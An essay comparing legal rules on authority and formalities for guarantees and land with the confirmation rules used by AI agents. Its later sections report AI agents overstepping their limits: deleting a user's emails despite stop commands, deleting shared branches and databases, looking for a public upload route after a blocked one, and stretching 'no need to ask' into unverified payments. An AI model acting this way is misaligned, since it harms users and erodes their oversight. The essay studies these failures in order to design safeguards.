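In Estates Gazette's *McLaughlin v Duffill*, Ms Duffill, a teacher working in Hertfordshire, wanted to sell her house in Stockport. The estate agents put it up for auction with a £140,000 reserve, but it didn't sell. On 14 July 2006, after several telephone calls with her about offers, an employee of the firm signed a contract to sell it for £115,000. She said she discovered this only when she came back two weeks later, and that she had never let anyone sign for her.

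The trial judge believed the estate agent, and the Court of Appeal upheld the sale. The 1989 Act requires a land contract to be signed "by or on behalf of" each party, and the court saw nothing in those words suggesting that the authority to sign must be in writing. But under the *Law of Property Act 1925*, anyone who signs a document transferring an interest in land for its owner does need written authority. If the document is a deed, the authority must also be in a deed, as Hong Kong's Estate Agents Authority explains in *Formation of agency*, a guide to similar common-law rules.

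Ms Duffill complained that the result was "a conveyance by an estate agent", because a judge could sign the transfer for her if she refused. She had a point, because the writing rule is supposed to spare courts from deciding who is telling the truth about a conversation, but the sale of a house depended on exactly that. Sellers do have some protection. Estates Gazette's *PP 2009/56* (2009) explains that an instruction to find a buyer doesn't by itself authorise the estate agent to sign. Most estate agents therefore ask for written authority.

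She would probably have won in California. Underwood Law's *What is the "equal dignities" doctrine?* describes a rule in many American states that if the law requires a contract to be in writing, the authority to make it must be in writing too. In a 2007 California case, one of four co-owners signed a contract to sell their property. The buyer couldn't enforce it against the other three, who had given no written authority. The rule doesn't apply to someone who merely writes the owner's name on the owner's behalf, because that person makes no decisions for the owner.

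Germany has the opposite default. Under section 167(2) of the Civil Code, authority doesn't need the form required for the transaction. The nurse in Leipzig can therefore authorise her brother by telephone to buy the €250,000 flat, although he must make the contract before a notary. In practice he will need a document with a certified signature to satisfy the land registry. If the seller is a business, the notary should also make sure that the nurse either comes in person or sends someone she trusts, not the seller's employee.

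German courts have made exceptions where the authority itself commits the person who gives it. Cramer (2018), in *Die Form der Vollmacht für öffentlich zu beurkundende Verträge*, notes that irrevocable authority to buy or sell land needs a notary. If the nurse couldn't withdraw her brother's authority, she would in effect be bound as soon as she gave it. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice also ruled that authority to fill in a blank guarantee must be in writing. Otherwise a guarantor could sign an empty form and let someone else choose the amount.

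Authority that needs no particular legal form can still defeat the purpose of requiring a notary. OLG München's *Wirksamkeit eines Grundstückskaufvertrages* (2024) concerned a wife who solely owned the family home. In 2007 she authorised her husband to sell it, even to himself, and a notary certified her signature. In 2013 he used this authority to buy the house for €600,000, payable over ten years. An expert had valued it at about €2 million, before deducting the husband's lifelong right to live there.

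She said she learned of the sale only the following April, which he disputed. A family court ordered him to restore her to the land register, but the appeal court in Munich rejected her claim. It held, among other things, that the authority remained valid even if it could not validly be made irrevocable. A notary had recorded the sale with all the usual formalities, but because the husband acted for both sides, his wife, who most needed an explanation, wasn't there to hear it.

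Swiss law raises the same problem. Cramer gives the example of someone in a pub who uses a paper napkin to authorise a chance acquaintance to sell their house. The settled case law of the Swiss Federal Court allows this. The traditional defence is that the owner can revoke the authority at any time, but that is little help if the acquaintance goes to a notary the next morning before the owner wakes up.

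Other countries avoid this result. Cramer reports that Italy and Spain require the authority to take the same form as the main contract. In Austria, the form requirement extends to the authority if its purpose is to make sure people are serious, but not if it only provides proof. The Austrian approach makes the most sense, because a representative's signature proves that a contract exists but can't show that the owner thought about it. However, people must know the purpose of a rule before they can follow it.

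### How Swiss law stops people avoiding the form of a guarantee

Switzerland treats guarantees more strictly than land. An individual normally needs a notary to guarantee more than 2,000 francs, and Article 493 of the Code of Obligations (translated at droit-bilingue.ch) blocks three ways of avoiding this requirement.

**Splitting the amount.** Suppose a nurse in Zurich agrees to guarantee her brother's loan of 6,000 francs. To save the notary's fee, the bank asks her to sign four guarantees of 1,500 francs and write each amount by hand. Because the split is meant to avoid the notary, each guarantee needs the form required for 6,000 francs, and without a notary none is valid. Unrelated guarantees aren't added together. If she guarantees 1,500 francs for her brother this year and 1,500 francs for a friend's unrelated loan next year, handwriting is enough for both. But it may be hard to prove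 why someone divided a sum.

Suppose the nurse has guaranteed 10,000 francs before a notary. She and the bank can change a minor term with a signed letter, but she must go back to the notary to raise the limit to 15,000 francs. She must also go back if the bank wants to turn a simple guarantee into a joint and several one. That would leave the amount at 10,000 francs, but the bank could pursue her sooner and she would be more likely to have to pay.

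If her brother's business partner takes over the debt and the bank releases her brother, her guarantee ends unless she has agreed to the change in writing. She had judged her brother's ability to repay, but may know nothing about his partner.

Suppose a woman is about to spend three months abroad and wants her cousin to sign a guarantee of 20,000 francs for her. The authority needs the same form as the guarantee, so she must see a notary before she leaves. A promise to the bank to give a guarantee later also needs this form. By contrast, she could authorise her cousin to sell her house with an informal note.

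Similarly, under French law, a private guarantor who authorises someone else to give the guarantee must make the same personal statement as if they were giving it themselves.

The Swiss rules on guarantees distinguish well between changes that increase the guarantor's risk and changes that don't. They would be a better model for land than the current Swiss law on authority, at least for private owners. For a company that buys and sells land every week, notarizing each authority would add a cost without teaching its directors anything.

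### Acts that nobody can do for another

Some acts are so personal that nobody can do them for another person, even with express authority. German law requires both partners to be present at their wedding. Cramer gives Swiss examples, including marriage contracts and the document in which a person chooses who will look after them if they lose mental capacity. The English Mental Capacity Act bars anyone from consenting to marriage or sexual relations, or voting in an election, on behalf of someone who lacks capacity.

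These rules depend on more than how important an act is. Under the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Civil Code* (2002), a member of an association can't send someone else to exercise their membership rights unless its articles allow it. So the nurse in Leipzig can authorise her brother to buy a flat, but she may not be able to send him to vote at her choir's annual meeting, because the choir's members chose to associate with her and not him.

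In *V ZR 159/23* (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) considered an agreement to transfer land that gave the former owner a "highly personal" right to have it back. The court held that this description doesn't normally stop a representative from asserting the right. Otherwise, a former owner who became too ill to act might be unable to use it when they needed it most.

Some laws even let people marry through a stand-in. Spanish law allows this for one partner, but the authority must be in a public document and name the person they will marry, and the other partner has to attend. Montana allows both partners to be absent if one of them lives there or is on active duty in the US armed forces.

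German authorities can recognise a proxy marriage that took place abroad if the absent partner had already chosen whom to marry and the proxy only spoke the words. They won't recognise a marriage in which the proxy chose the spouse.

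## What do AI agents ask about now, and do people read what they approve?

A human representative can check a civil code to see which acts need the owner's express permission. Developers of AI agents mostly write their own lists of such acts. These lists mainly cover deleting, sending and paying, and rarely mention gifts or guarantees, which most of the codes specifically name.

### The rules in use

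*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The paper also includes the written test used to determine when the agent must ask its user.

Developers label each type of action in advance. Scrolling down a page is never irreversible, so the agent just does it. Uploading a file always counts as irreversible, so the user must approve it. Clicking a button is harder to classify, because one button opens a menu and another places an order. For these cases, a second language model looks at the proposed action and the conversation so far, and answers four questions:

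- Could the action have real-world consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
- Does it affect data, privacy or the state of the system in a significant way?
- Could it have a significant effect on other people or organisations?

The agent must ask for confirmation if any answer is yes or if the model is unsure. The instructions give submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase as examples.

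Twelve people tried the agent on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Several wanted to approve payments, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no, which would let someone ask for a smaller pizza without rejecting the whole order.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, originally asked by default before it changed any file or ran any command. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

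According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model does not check file reads or edits to the project's own files, since programmers can review those edits later. It has more than 20 default rules for other actions, such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown outside sources, and interfering with other people's work.

The model also has to decide what the user has authorised, and its instructions on this point resemble the civil codes. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, just as a general power to look after a widow's property doesn't authorise her nephew to sell her flat.

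Amazon's advice to designers, Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), has the clearest scale, recommending three levels of friction. For routine tools, the user can give permission once, for the current conversation, or permanently. A single consequential action, such as releasing new software to customers, needs its own approval. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, the user must also type a confirmation phrase. Typing the phrase is a little like the French rule that guarantors must enter the amount themselves. Amazon also tells designers to explain whether the user can reverse an action, and to cancel the action if the user never replies.

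OpenAI launched Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025. OpenAI trained it to ask before significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse some tasks, such as bank transactions.

Payments can also use signed mandates, as in the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025. A user who is present signs a mandate for a particular basket at a particular price. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, they sign a mandate in advance with conditions such as a price limit. This is close to express authority in the civil codes, except that the codes usually name a kind of act and the mandate can also cap the amount.

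### Which of the four criteria appear?

The table compares four of these rules with the features that seem to recur in the law of form.

| Rule | Irreversibility | Magnitude | Rarity | One-sidedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Yes | Loosely, as significant impact | No | No |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Yes | Indirectly, for example through mass deletion | No | No |
| Amazon's guidance | Yes | Yes, as potential impact | Only for repeated use of a tool | No |
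| Agent Payments Protocol | No | Yes, through a price limit | No | No |

Irreversibility is the most common criterion for when agents ask for confirmation, although it explained the legal rules rather poorly. It may be common because an agent can delete a database in a second, whereas a person who sells a flat has weeks to notice a mistake.

Agents hardly ever ask because a decision is rare for the user. Amazon lets users stop approving a tool that the agent calls often, which is similar to exempting experienced merchants from having to sign their guarantees. But an agent's frequent use of a tool doesn't show that the user has often faced that kind of decision. If the nurse in Leeds permanently allows a payment tool while buying a £20 train ticket, the same permission could cover a £2,000 holiday unless the tool has its own limit. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a proposal for safer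 agents, comes closer to a rarity test by recommending that agents ask before steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or "outside ordinary scope".

One-sidedness isn't among the criteria. Under Magentic-UI's test, the nurse would have to approve a £400 donation, but only for the same reasons she would have to approve a £400 dishwasher. Emails are a bigger problem. The agent would ask for approval in the same way whether an email guaranteed her brother's £50,000 loan or confirmed lunch. If she approves ten lunch emails a week, she may well approve the guarantee too.

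Magentic-UI and Claude Code both take account of effects on other people, which also help explain the legal rules for land and marriage. For example, Claude Code's rules cover deleting jobs that the agent didn't start, because a colleague may need them.

### Do people read the requests?

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97%.

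A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.5% of all requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they read some of what it shows them. A plan is easier to understand than a line of code, and people can reject a plan because they dislike it, even if they don't think it's dangerous.

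Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. At some point, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed only six that testers had rejected.

The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue.

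Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. A programmer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own work. But only a very large difference in motivation would turn 13.6% into good protection.

In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. In one case, the user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change but had not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

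Some people turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't tell the user what they needed to know. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

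*Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. This matters if an agent learns from past approvals, because someone who clicks "yes" 40 times to finish work before 6 p.m. hasn't decided that the agent should stop asking.

### Would people do better with rules of their own?

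Programmers approving commands are an unusual case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The approval requests described each action in plain language, including any price.

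One group approved or rejected each of the 18 actions. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unnecessary ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

The third group, which had chosen its rules in advance, blocked only 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. The difference from the first group was statistically significant, but the difference from the second was not after correction for multiple comparisons.

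The main reason is that people rarely decided in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group.

Some of this gap could arise because people who strongly objected to an action had already chosen "never" and so didn't get a request. That can't explain all of it, because 60% of the unnecessary actions in the third group went ahead, even when the total includes those that people's rules blocked automatically. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment didn't test this.

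Not every approval was a mistake. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the task but would be welcome to many travellers. But 35% of the first group, and 59% of those in the third group who were asked, let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and it is harder to see why anyone would want that.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that fewer requests always produce more careful answers. The first group got the most requests and blocked the most unnecessary actions, even though they spent only about eight seconds on each request. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire people out, since Anthropic reported the lowest rejection rate after 50 or more. The groups also differed in ways other than the number of requests.

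Fuller's point that forms must be reserved for important transactions probably applies to agents' requests for confirmation too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, only a tiny fraction of the agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending a message to someone outside the organisation. An agent that asked only about those actions would interrupt its user far less often than one that asked about every command.

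### Warnings and hidden mistakes

Even people who look at an agent's work can miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that hidden checks caught, producing a visible failure, and sometimes had a fault that those checks missed.

The participants easily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults, even when they felt very confident. Some made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, while others saw evidence of it but misread it. The researchers tracked where people looked and what they clicked, and found that many stayed active without examining the part that mattered.

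In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. The person said the discovery "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check more carefully. A warning therefore seems to work best when it points to something specific that has gone wrong. But the most dangerous requests often look normal. A payment to a fraudster's account may have the right amount, the right reference and a plausible name.

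When a request consists only of "Allow payment?", the user has nothing specific to check. The solicitor in the *Etridge* procedure at least gets the borrower's financial details.

### How often should an agent check in?

Users can also check an agent's work at intervals instead of approving each action. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when these checks save the most time.

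In an initial study, eight people used existing agents. When the result looked wrong, most of them searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. An early mistake therefore takes a long time to fix if people check only at the end, but checking after every step wastes time if the agent is usually right.

The model compares possible times for the next check. For each one, it adds up:

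- the time the check itself takes;
- the chance that every step so far is right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task;
- for each step where the first mistake could have happened, the chance that it happened there, multiplied by the time needed to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task.

For example, if each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the first mistake comes at step three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

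Suppose an agent fills a shopping cart in eight steps of 20 seconds each, and gets step two wrong. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If she also checks after step four, it must redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. The extra check is worthwhile here if it takes less than 80 seconds, ignoring the time she saves in finding the mistake, but she also has to make it when the agent makes no mistakes.

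Forty-eight people tested the schedule on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. It cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%) compared with checking only at the end. Tasks took about 29% less time when the mistake came early, almost the same time when it came in the middle, and 4.5% longer when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the schedule.

The researchers simulated unreliable agents, assuming that each step was right 87.5% to 93% of the time, which gives about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task without a mistake. Nearly every trial also contained an error, so participants had good reason to pay attention. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks, and its users might be less alert when a check came.

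The model also measures only time. If an agent gets 999 bank transfers in 1,000 right, stopping before each one will usually waste time, but the one mistake could cost someone their savings. In the model, the user also checks work after the agent has done it, which is fine for a shopping cart but too late for a transfer. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest studying compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

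### When "don't ask" becomes a habit

Many agents now keep notes about their users between sessions so that people don't have to repeat their preferences. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) showed how these notes can turn permission for a small chore into permission for almost anything.

The researchers gave AI models 20 minor coding jobs, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model finished the job and could write a note for later. In a new session, it faced a simulated task with much higher stakes that called for asking the user or checking something first. One agent that had noted "do not ask for confirmation" during a clean-up later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified.

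The two main models acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of cases when they had no memory of the chore. When they had their own notes, the rates were as follows:

| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Below 1% | 66% to 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Below 1% | 35% to 58% |

The ranges cover four sets of tasks. The notes came only from coding chores, but they did about as much harm in everyday situations as in coding. Although the user had asked for fewer interruptions, the notes also made the models skip safety checks that wouldn't have involved the user.

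Part of the problem was how the models wrote the notes. They turned a permission given during one clean-up into a general rule, such as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 notes checked for scope, 93% were rated broader than what the user had said.

Better notes wouldn't solve the whole problem. Some models got the full transcript of the earlier conversation instead, which showed exactly what the user had agreed to, but they still applied that permission too widely and acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. The ratings of the notes also didn't reliably predict which ones would cause harm, so a user who reads an agent's notes may miss the dangerous ones.

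The researchers designed the tasks to expose this failure, loaded the notes automatically, and tested mostly Anthropic's models, so the rates don't measure how often it happens to real users. But the later tasks were the same with and without the notes, which is strong evidence that the notes caused the unsafe actions.

An agent could instead treat "no need to ask" the way Swiss law treats a spouse's consent to a guarantee, which covers only that guarantee. The agent would then apply the permission only to the to-do file.

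### Agents that don't stop

A confirmation rule fails if the agent does not stop to ask, even if the rule is well written and the user reads requests carefully.

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text that the agent could fail to follow, and nothing else prevented it from deleting her email.

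Anthropic describes similar incidents from its own log. In one, someone asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job". Claude searched for running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it without checking whose it was.

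Agents don't reliably stop either when they have information showing that an action is harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each task included a fact about a person that made the requested action harmful. In tests where a DeepSeek model had to pass through the page with this fact, it opened the page every time but still confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared.

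The agents did even worse when the fact was in an email that they didn't have to open. They almost never opened it, and more than 90% of runs ended in harm. They stopped in eight of the nine runs where they did open it. Nine runs are too few to say much, but they suggest that some agents would stop more often if they looked around first.

Agents may also look for another route after a user says no. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but still did more than anyone had asked. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. People look for other routes too, which is why Switzerland has a rule against splitting a large guarantee into small ones.

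One remedy is to put the rule in separate software that the agent can't ignore. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and can block an action or hold it until the user answers. The program still has to recognise what each tool does. In a test with a "never" rule for each kind of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have covered.

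## Which actions should an AI agent confirm first, and how?

Users can read only so many requests carefully, so an agent should start with the actions where asking is likely to prevent the most harm. The four criteria can help to estimate that harm, and one way to combine them is a short decision rule. No statute or court states this rule. It is a construction from the legal material, with some help from decision theory. The agent should ask for confirmation when

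p × L × (1 − r) × d > c

- p is the chance that the user would refuse the action after thinking about it properly.
- L is what the user loses if the agent takes an action they would have refused.
- r is the share of that loss the user can recover afterwards.
- d is the chance that the user spots the problem when the agent asks.
- c is the cost of asking, which includes the user's time, the interruption, and the tendency to read later requests less carefully.

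If the agent acts without asking, the user's expected loss is p × L × (1 − r), where p is the probability that the user doesn't want the action, L is the loss if so, and r is the share of that loss that can be recovered. If the agent asks first, the user catches a share d of the unwanted actions, which reduces the expected loss by d × p × L × (1 − r). The agent should ask when that reduction outweighs the burden of the question.

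Irreversibility makes r small, and magnitude makes L large. One-sidedness also raises L, because the user gets nothing in return. If an agent spends £100 on headphones that are worth only £60 to the user, she loses £40. If it gives £100 to a charity she wouldn't have chosen, she loses the whole £100.

p is higher for rare actions. An agent that has ordered the same ink 30 times has good evidence that the user wants it, but it has no such evidence about her first guarantee. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the chance that an agent gets a step right after each success or failure, and the same method could estimate p. If the starting estimate counts as much as ten past actions with one objection, p starts at 10% and falls to 1% after 90 more actions without an objection.

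*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published rule. Its agent estimates how well it would do by acting now and after each possible answer to a question. It asks only if the expected improvement is larger than the cost of asking. For example, if an agent has a 40% chance of booking the wrong flight and the mistake would cost £50, a reliable answer is worth £20.

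Dong and colleagues tested this on tasks with different stakes, such as guessing an animal for one point or diagnosing a disease for ten. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method has no separate term for a user who approves without reading, so the rule here includes d.

### Worked cases

Suppose a student in Leeds has an agent that can read her email, shop, make payments and manage her files. The illustrative figures below assume that she spots 70% of unwanted actions when the agent asks for confirmation, and that each request costs her £0.50.

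| Action | p | L | 1 − r | Saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering ink | 0.05 | £40 | 0.1 | £0.14 |
| Deleting a backup when a tested copy exists | 0.02 | £2,000 | 0.01 | £0.28 |
| Buying £100 headphones | 0.1 | £40 | 0.25 | £0.70 |
| Donating £100 | 0.1 | £100 | 1 | £7 |
| Deleting the last copy of her research data | 0.02 | £2,000 | 1 | £28 |
| Guaranteeing a flatmate's rent | 0.2 | £1,800 | 1 | £252 |
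| Signing a 12-month lease | 0.3 | £9,600 | 0.25 | £504 |

The agent should reorder the ink without asking, since returning the wrong cartridges would cost her only about £4. It should ask about the headphones, though the case for asking is only slightly stronger than the case against.

She would have to pay at most £1,800 under the guarantee, and only if her flatmate doesn't pay. If there is a 10% chance of that, her expected loss is £180 and the saving from asking falls to £25.20, which is still 50 times the cost of the question.

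The lease commits her to £800 a month. If she hates the flat, she may find a replacement tenant after three months and so lose about a quarter of the rent. She would lose less if she stayed and paid only slightly too much.

The two deletions differ only in whether another copy exists, which an agent can easily misjudge. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so a single command deleted both without any confirmation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes months of lost data and a 30-hour outage. A backup should therefore count towards r only if the same mistake can't destroy it.

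The rule also shows why a single spending limit works badly. Using the figures above, the agent should ask before ink orders of about £143 or more, but before donations of about £7 or more. With a £100 limit for everything, it would ask unnecessarily about a £110 ink order but make a £90 donation without asking.

### How sure are the numbers?

The conclusion for the large cases doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but if the student were equally inattentive, asking about the guarantee would still save about £49.

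The decision to ask about small purchases depends more on the assumed £0.50 cost of asking. Participants in Yan's study who had to approve or reject every action took about eight seconds over each one, which is worth less than 3p at £12 an hour. If time were the only cost, the agent should ask even about the ink. The £0.50 figure is reasonable only if interruptions and approval fatigue cost far more than the reading time. Asking can also block necessary actions, since the same participants rejected about 6% of the actions that their tasks required.

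The burden of asking also depends on what else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention. It shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can carry on while the question waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. In simulations, the paper's method cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The agents in the study ask for missing information, such as which time zone a sales report should use, not permission. But a request to approve a donation also takes longer to reach the user if five trivial questions are ahead of it.

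Organisations can get some evidence about d from how people respond. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Very fast approvals may mean nobody is reading. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, since a good agent also gets few rejections.

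### Matching the request to the stakes

An inattentive user makes d small, and the rule then seems to recommend not asking at all. That would be a bad response to a serious risk. It is usually better to change the request so that people notice more, in the same way that the law uses stronger forms for some acts than for others. A scale for agents could have six levels:

| Form | Where it fits | Example | Legal parallel |
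|---|---|---|---|
| Act and report | Small, recoverable losses | Reordering ink | An everyday sale |
| Delay with undo | Mistakes that people notice quickly | Holding an email for a minute | Cancelling an online order |
| Yes or no | Moderate losses | Buying headphones | A signature |
| Typing the amount | Larger or one-sided losses | Donating £100 | A French guarantor's statement |
| Second channel and a wait | Losses that could take months to repair | Guaranteeing rent | A German land purchase |
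| Left to the person | Acts that nobody should do for another | Marrying or voting | The rules on personal presence |

When the agent acts and then reports what it did, the user can still correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this in its calculation, because the agent learns what the user wants from a correction, just as it would from an answer. If the student returns the ink and says she prefers refills, the agent learns her preference at the cost of postage.

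Unlike a request, a delay with an undo button raises r without changing d. If the agent holds an email for a minute, the student can cancel it before it is sent. This suits a message to the wrong person, which she may notice at once, but it won't help with a lease whose problems take weeks to appear.

A yes-or-no request has to describe the action in words the user understands. IMDA describes a Tencent coding agent that explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. Under Amazon's Cloudscape guidelines, designers should not pre-select the approve button for risky actions, because a stray press of Enter could confirm one.

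Typing the amount makes the user look at the figure that matters. A fixed phrase such as "delete" is weaker because people can learn to type it without thinking. IMDA suggests that organisations could ask people for a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. This would suit a company's payments team better than a student buying headphones.

A second channel sends the request to the user through something the agent doesn't control, such as a separate app on her phone. If an attacker has tricked the agent into describing a payment wrongly, the app can still show the real recipient and amount.

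A stricter form of confirmation is worthwhile when the extra loss it prevents exceeds its extra cost. Suppose a yes-or-no request catches 70% of unwanted actions and costs £0.50, typing the amount catches 80% and costs £1, and a second channel with a day's wait catches 90% and costs £11. Typing the amount is then better than a yes-or-no request when the expected loss without asking, p × L × (1 − r), exceeds £5, and the second channel with a wait is better still above £100. The donation, with an expected loss of £10, would need typing, while the guarantee (£360) and the lease (£720) would need the second channel and the wait.

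If a yes-or-no request caught only 13.6% of unwanted actions and typing the amount still caught 80%, a yes-or-no request would never be the best choice. The agent should either ask the student to type the amount or not mention the action at all. The 80% figure should be tested before anyone relies on it, though, because typing could become a habit too.

### A waiting rule that already exists

Singapore's banks already have a waiting rule for large transfers. *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025*, an announcement by the Association of Banks in Singapore, describes the rule, which covers accounts with at least S$50,000. If a transaction, added to withdrawals over the past 24 hours, takes out more than half the balance, the bank holds that transaction and all later ones for 24 hours, or rejects them.

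Suppose a customer has S$60,000 and a fraudster persuades her to make three transfers of S$11,000. The first two go through, but the third brings the total to S$33,000, so the bank puts it on hold. *Shared Responsibility Framework*, a customer guide from the bank OCBC, says the hold gives people time to cancel and that customers can't opt out of it.

The rule measures magnitude relative to what the customer has, unlike the fixed Swiss threshold for guarantees. It also takes account of rarity by exempting recurring standing instructions and payments to recognised billing organisations, according to ABS's *FAQs on banks enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining* (2025). But it can delay a genuine house deposit by a day, and it doesn't protect someone with S$40,000, even if that is all she has.

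A similar rule could apply to agents' payments. It would be a useful last safeguard because it wouldn't depend on how the agent describes the payment or what the user has already approved.

### Splitting, widening and standing permission

The law of guarantees and authority suggests several improvements to a rule that looks at one action at a time.

An agent should add up split actions when deciding whether to ask for confirmation. With the figures for donations, asking about a £6 gift saves only £0.42, so the agent can make the gift without asking. If it makes 60 such gifts in a month, they total £360 and asking would save £25.20. The Swiss test for guarantees depends on why someone split the sum, so it would be awkward to apply to software. A fixed period, as in the banks' rule, is easier. The agent could add up everything of the same kind, or everything for the same recipient, over the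 past month.

**An agent should ask again when the risk grows.** It could follow the Swiss rule for changes to a guarantee, which requires the full form again only if the guarantor's risk grows. If the student approves a refundable hotel room for £200 and only a non-refundable one is left at that price, the agent should ask again because r has fallen. If the hotel only moves breakfast from 8.00 to 8.30, the agent doesn't need to ask.

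Similarly, even after a developer permanently approves a command for downloading documentation, Tencent's coding agent can require fresh approval for a later command that resembles it but also writes an unexpected file.

**Permission for grave acts should be specific.** An instruction to "sort out my housing" shouldn't let an agent guarantee a flatmate's rent, just as a general mandate doesn't let a French or Philippine representative give a guarantee. A standing permission for a grave act should name the kind of act, set a maximum and expire. IMDA gives the example of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company. Before each monthly run, the head of HR authorises the agent to see particular records and caps the total transfer. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those limits.

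Most products have no such limits. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They warn that each click on "always allow" expands the agent's permissions, and that nothing systematically narrows those permissions. Setting an expiry date on them is a simple remedy.

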